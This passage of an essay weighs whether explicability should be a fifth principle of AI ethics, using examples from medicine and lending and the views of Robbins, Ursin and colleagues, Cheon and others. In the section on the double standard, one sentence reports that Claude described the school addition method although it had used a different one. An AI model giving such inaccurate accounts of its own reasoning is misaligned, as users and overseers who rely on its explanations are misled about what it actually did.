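Part of the argument still holds. Robbins imagines a diagnostic model that relies on a very specific eye colour. A doctor couldn't say whether that was a good reason for the diagnosis. Researchers could investigate it and might learn something, but the explanation couldn't justify today's diagnosis. An explanation therefore gives someone control only over reasons she can judge. A loan officer would immediately recognise "race" as a bad reason, but she might see nothing wrong with "bank branch", even if it was a proxy for race.

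### Do the four older principles already cover it?

In *Explicability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, the medical ethicists Ursin, Timmermann and Steger (2021) accept the demand for explanations but see no need to make explicability a fifth principle. They examined seven white papers and statements that associations of radiologists and radiographers issued between 2018 and 2020. All seven included a demand for some form of explicability because AI systems are opaque. The French associations were especially strict, saying that doctors must not use an algorithm's result, even as a second opinion, if they can't explain it to the patient.

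Ursin and his co-authors then traced the reasons for explaining back to the existing principles:

| Reason for explaining | Existing principle |
|---|---|
| Doctors can check results and prevent errors from harming patients | Non-maleficence and beneficence |
| Patients need to understand a diagnosis before they consent to treatment | Autonomy |
| Patients can ask for a justification if they are denied care | Justice |

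If the four principles already generate all these duties, a fifth adds nothing. It may also do harm, because each new principle can dilute the others and make their interactions harder to follow. There are already lists of seven principles for public health and ten for global health nursing, and a proposal for AI in nuclear medicine has sixteen. Ursin and his co-authors still find the word "explicability" useful because it reminds doctors that informing a patient takes more than disclosure. Doctors also have to work out how a finding came about and explain it in terms that suit the patient's knowledge.

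Seven documents can show how radiologists justify explicability, but not whether it is a principle, so the case for it depends on the conceptual argument. That argument is convincing in medicine, where doctors already need their patients' informed consent, but lenders have no such tradition.

Other critics have extended the argument to AI in general. They hold that a principle should state something that matters in its own right, whereas people demand explicability for the sake of something else. If a system timed traffic lights well, harmed nobody and treated all districts fairly, it's hard to see what would be ethically wrong with it, even if nobody could explain how it worked. These critics also see the choice between an accurate black box and a less accurate but readable medical model as a conflict between the benefit of accuracy and the patient's autonomy or safety. In their view, explicability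 matters in that case only because autonomy or safety requires it.

The traffic example assumes that someone knows the system is fair. The critics accept this, and conclude that the other principles require explicability when it is needed to know whether a system satisfies them. In some cases, an audit of outcomes could provide that knowledge instead.

Defenders of the fifth principle reply that this sets the standard for a principle too high. In the early form of the four-principle approach, the principles were "mid-level", meaning that people with different moral theories could accept them without agreeing on why, and doctors could use them to guide practice. Explicability could be mid-level too. A utilitarian and a Kantian can both agree that doctors must understand their tools well enough to answer for the results, and the principle turns that agreement into a demand on developers. It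 also would not be the first principle about other principles. Bioethicists have discussed a principle of mutuality, under which people should look for ways to satisfy all the basic values together instead of sacrificing one to another.

*Ethical-legal implications of AI-powered healthcare in critical perspective* also favours a fifth principle and connects the problem of inexplicable AI to informed consent, medical device certification and liability.

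The mid-level reply shows that a principle can have a supporting role, but it doesn't identify a duty that the other four leave out. The agreement it relies on may also be shallow, since a utilitarian would want doctors to understand a tool only when that improves the results. The two sides would give a hospital much the same instructions unless it weighed explicability separately, which would count an unexplained diagnosis twice, against autonomy and against explicability. AI4People's committee didn't ask for that, because it included explicability to make the other four principles workable. The number of principles therefore matters less than how much accuracy people should give up for an explanation.

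### Accuracy before reasons

Kempt and colleagues observed in 2022 that a growing number of authors want explainability to play a smaller role, while others want it to play a larger one. In medicine, the case for a smaller role starts from how little doctors know about why treatments work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain.

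Plausible theories have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. If trials are a better guide than theories, hospitals should choose the AI model that performs best in trials and use it only for the tasks on which researchers have tested it. A hospital that preferred a less accurate model because doctors could follow its reasoning would be putting patients at risk.

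Supporters of this view argue that the network in the asthma case correctly predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often, given the care they usually received. It was wrong only as a guide to which patients could do without that care. On this account, the hospital needed a clear statement of what the network predicted.

But testing the network on more patient records wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received the same intensive care. A trial in which doctors followed the network's advice might have revealed it, but only by putting patients with asthma at risk. The researchers avoided that trial because they had read the rule. Tests can replace explanations in many cases, but they are a poor substitute when the test data reflect the practice that the model would change.

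Herzog (2022), in *On the Ethical and Epistemological Utility of Explicable AI in Medicine*, opposes the notion that "whatever heals is right". He argues that explicable algorithms strengthen autonomy, beneficence and fairness, for example in direct contact between patients and doctors. He also expects them to help medical practice inform science in the longer term. The asthma rule fits this second claim, since it was a sign that early, aggressive treatment was saving lives.

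The strength of these arguments depends on how large the benefits are. The trials with doctors found that explanations sometimes improved diagnoses and sometimes made no difference. Giving up accuracy for scientific progress would also harm present patients to help mostly future ones. A hospital could avoid some of this conflict by using the more accurate model now while researchers study how it works.

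Other objections to black boxes depend less on health outcomes. Bjerring and Busch (2020) argue that black-box medicine conflicts with patient-centred medicine, in which doctor and patient share information and deliberate together. If a model recommends surgery over medication and the doctor doesn't know what the recommendation is based on, a patient who cares more about avoiding pain than living longer can't tell whether it suits her. *Inexplicable AI in Medicine as a Form of Epistemic Oppression* (2022) goes further and describes the use of such systems as an intrinsically wrong form of exclusion from knowledge.

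Lithium poses a problem for the broadest version of this claim. Patients take it without knowing how it works, and few people would call that oppression. But they do know what it is for and what side effects to expect. This suggests that patients are entitled to the information that bears on their choice, which may be much less than a full account of how an AI model works.

Theunissen and Browning (2022), in *Putting explainable AI in context*, argue that the debate has wrongly looked for technological solutions, and they propose institutional explanations instead. For example, a hospital might tell patients how it tested a model, who approved it and when doctors may overrule it. A patient would then know who is responsible for the model, but not why it reached her diagnosis.

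### Who is owed an explanation?

Robbins thinks the explanation should go to the person using the system. A map of the areas in a brain scan that led to a diagnosis would probably mean nothing to the patient, but the doctor is responsible for the diagnosis and can judge whether those areas matter. Similarly, a refused loan applicant may learn that her debt is high relative to her income, but only someone who knows lending can say whether the ratio justifies a refusal. He accepts that people in her position should sometimes get explanations for other ethical reasons, such as being able to contest a mistake, but he doesn't regard this as the purpose of the principle.

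Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, agrees that users need explanations but argues that the people affected need them too. Cheon treats explicability as a prima facie duty, which means that it holds unless a weightier consideration overrides it. It applies when a model assesses people in ways that affect their lives, as in decisions about loans, jobs or parole. Developers, the organisations that adopt their models, and regulators share the duty, and they owe it to two groups for different reasons:

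| Who is owed an explanation | Why | At the lender |
|---|---|---|
| People who make decisions with the model | Autonomy | The loan officer can decide for herself whether to follow the score |
| People whom the decisions affect | Warranted trust | The applicant has good grounds for trusting how the lender decides |

The word "warranted" matters because a company might profit from making people trust its model more, whether or not they should. Cheon also distinguishes trust from reliance. If a tool fails, its user is disappointed, but someone who trusts another person can be betrayed. To deserve trust, a person has to be competent and take account of the interests of whoever is counting on her. A model can't take account of anyone's interests, though the people and institutions around it can.

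Cheon partly agrees with those who put accuracy first, accepting that a pill with an unknown mechanism needs no further explanation if it is safe and effective and people know when to use it. A loan decision is different because applicants also expect a fair procedure, which accurate predictions don't guarantee.

The duty can also give way to other concerns. Much greater accuracy may justify some opacity in a diagnostic model, and an emergency may leave no time for explanations. A detailed account of a hiring decision could expose private information about an applicant. A simple, readable model might rely on stand-ins for race or gender, so that explicability conflicts with fairness. Cheon adds that such trade-offs are legitimate only if the people affected accept them. This is demanding because a lender, for example, would have to ask its applicants whether they accept a trade-off instead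 of deciding for them.

Trust is a weaker reason for lenders to write to applicants than it seems. An applicant usually can't verify the letter but an independent auditor can, so warranted trust may depend more on what the lender shows the auditor.

A better reason to inform the applicant is that she knows things the loan officer doesn't. Robbins is right that she may be unable to judge lending standards, but she is the person most likely to notice that the credit bureau has recorded someone else's debt as hers. To catch mistakes in both the standards and the data, the lender needs to inform the officer, who can judge whether debt should count, as well as the applicant, who can judge whether the figure is correct.

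### The charge of a double standard

Norvig's objection, that people are also bad at explaining their own decisions, applies to doctors too. *Ethical considerations about artificial intelligence for prognostication in intensive care* (Beil, Proft and colleagues, 2019) says the opacity of AI is not fundamentally different from that of human thinking, and notes that doctors can treat even conventional risk scores like black boxes.

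Critics can argue that if explicability, the fifth principle, applies to every opaque decision, doctors violate it whenever they rely on intuition. But if it applies only to AI, its defenders demand more of machines than of people.

Beil and colleagues note that someone who doubts a doctor can ask her to justify her conclusion. In 2019 they knew of no design framework for AI systems that would support a similar relationship. This difference between doctors and AI systems has narrowed, because a language model now answers such questions in fluent prose. But both the doctor's answer and the model's may be inaccurate. Psychologists have found that people's stated reasons often differ from the real causes of their actions. Similarly, Claude described the addition method taught in school, though it had used a different one.

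Defenders of explicability also argue that people can find reasons for a doctor's decision even if she can't state them. Doctors absorb norms from their training, their colleagues and clinical guidelines, and an outsider can study those norms. A model, on this view, has no comparable background. The asthma rule is evidence that the contrast is less sharp, because the explanation for the rule lay in how hospitals treated patients. But a large network contains no readable rule that could prompt people to look for such an explanation.

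A flawed model can also affect everyone who applies for a loan, not just the applicants a single prejudiced officer deals with. But models are easier to test. An auditor can rerun 500 applications through a model with one detail changed, which wouldn't work with an officer who remembers the first version.

Robbins avoids the dilemma by applying the same standard to each decision, whoever makes it. He excuses the mole classifier partly because dermatologists also struggle to say what a malignant mole looks like, and nobody requires them to. Under this standard, a refused loan applicant is owed reasons whether a person or a network refused her. Equal treatment can also mean requiring more of people. If loan officers can't explain their refusals, the lender could make them write down their reasons before deciding, instead of accepting a model that gives none.

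### What remains in dispute

Some of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "explicability". If it means both intelligibility and accountability, hardly anyone in this debate rejects accountability. Robbins objects to requiring reasons for every output, but not to disclosing how developers chose their training data. Ursin and his co-authors want doctors to explain their findings and object only to making explicability a fifth principle of bioethics.

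The parties still disagree about whether to use an opaque model when it predicts better than any readable one. Robbins would not let lenders use it to refuse loans. Cheon might, given a good enough reason and the consent of the people affected. Those who put accuracy first would allow such a model in medicine if trials supported it. More evidence could make the dispute less pressing for loans, because lenders will rarely face this choice if Rudin is right that readable models usually predict as well from tables of meaningful features.

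Evidence can't settle whether people are owed explanations that would be of no use to them. Suppose a lender's data are correct, an audit has found no unfairness, and a refused applicant can do nothing to improve her score. If explanations matter only because they prevent harm and correct mistakes, the lender owes her nothing more. But patients may want to understand their condition even when nobody can treat it, and Ursin and his co-authors argue that a doctor who is unwilling to explain it fails to treat the patient as an equal. If the same is true of lenders, justice and respect for the applicant's autonomy require the lender to give her an explanation, whether or not explicability is a fifth principle.
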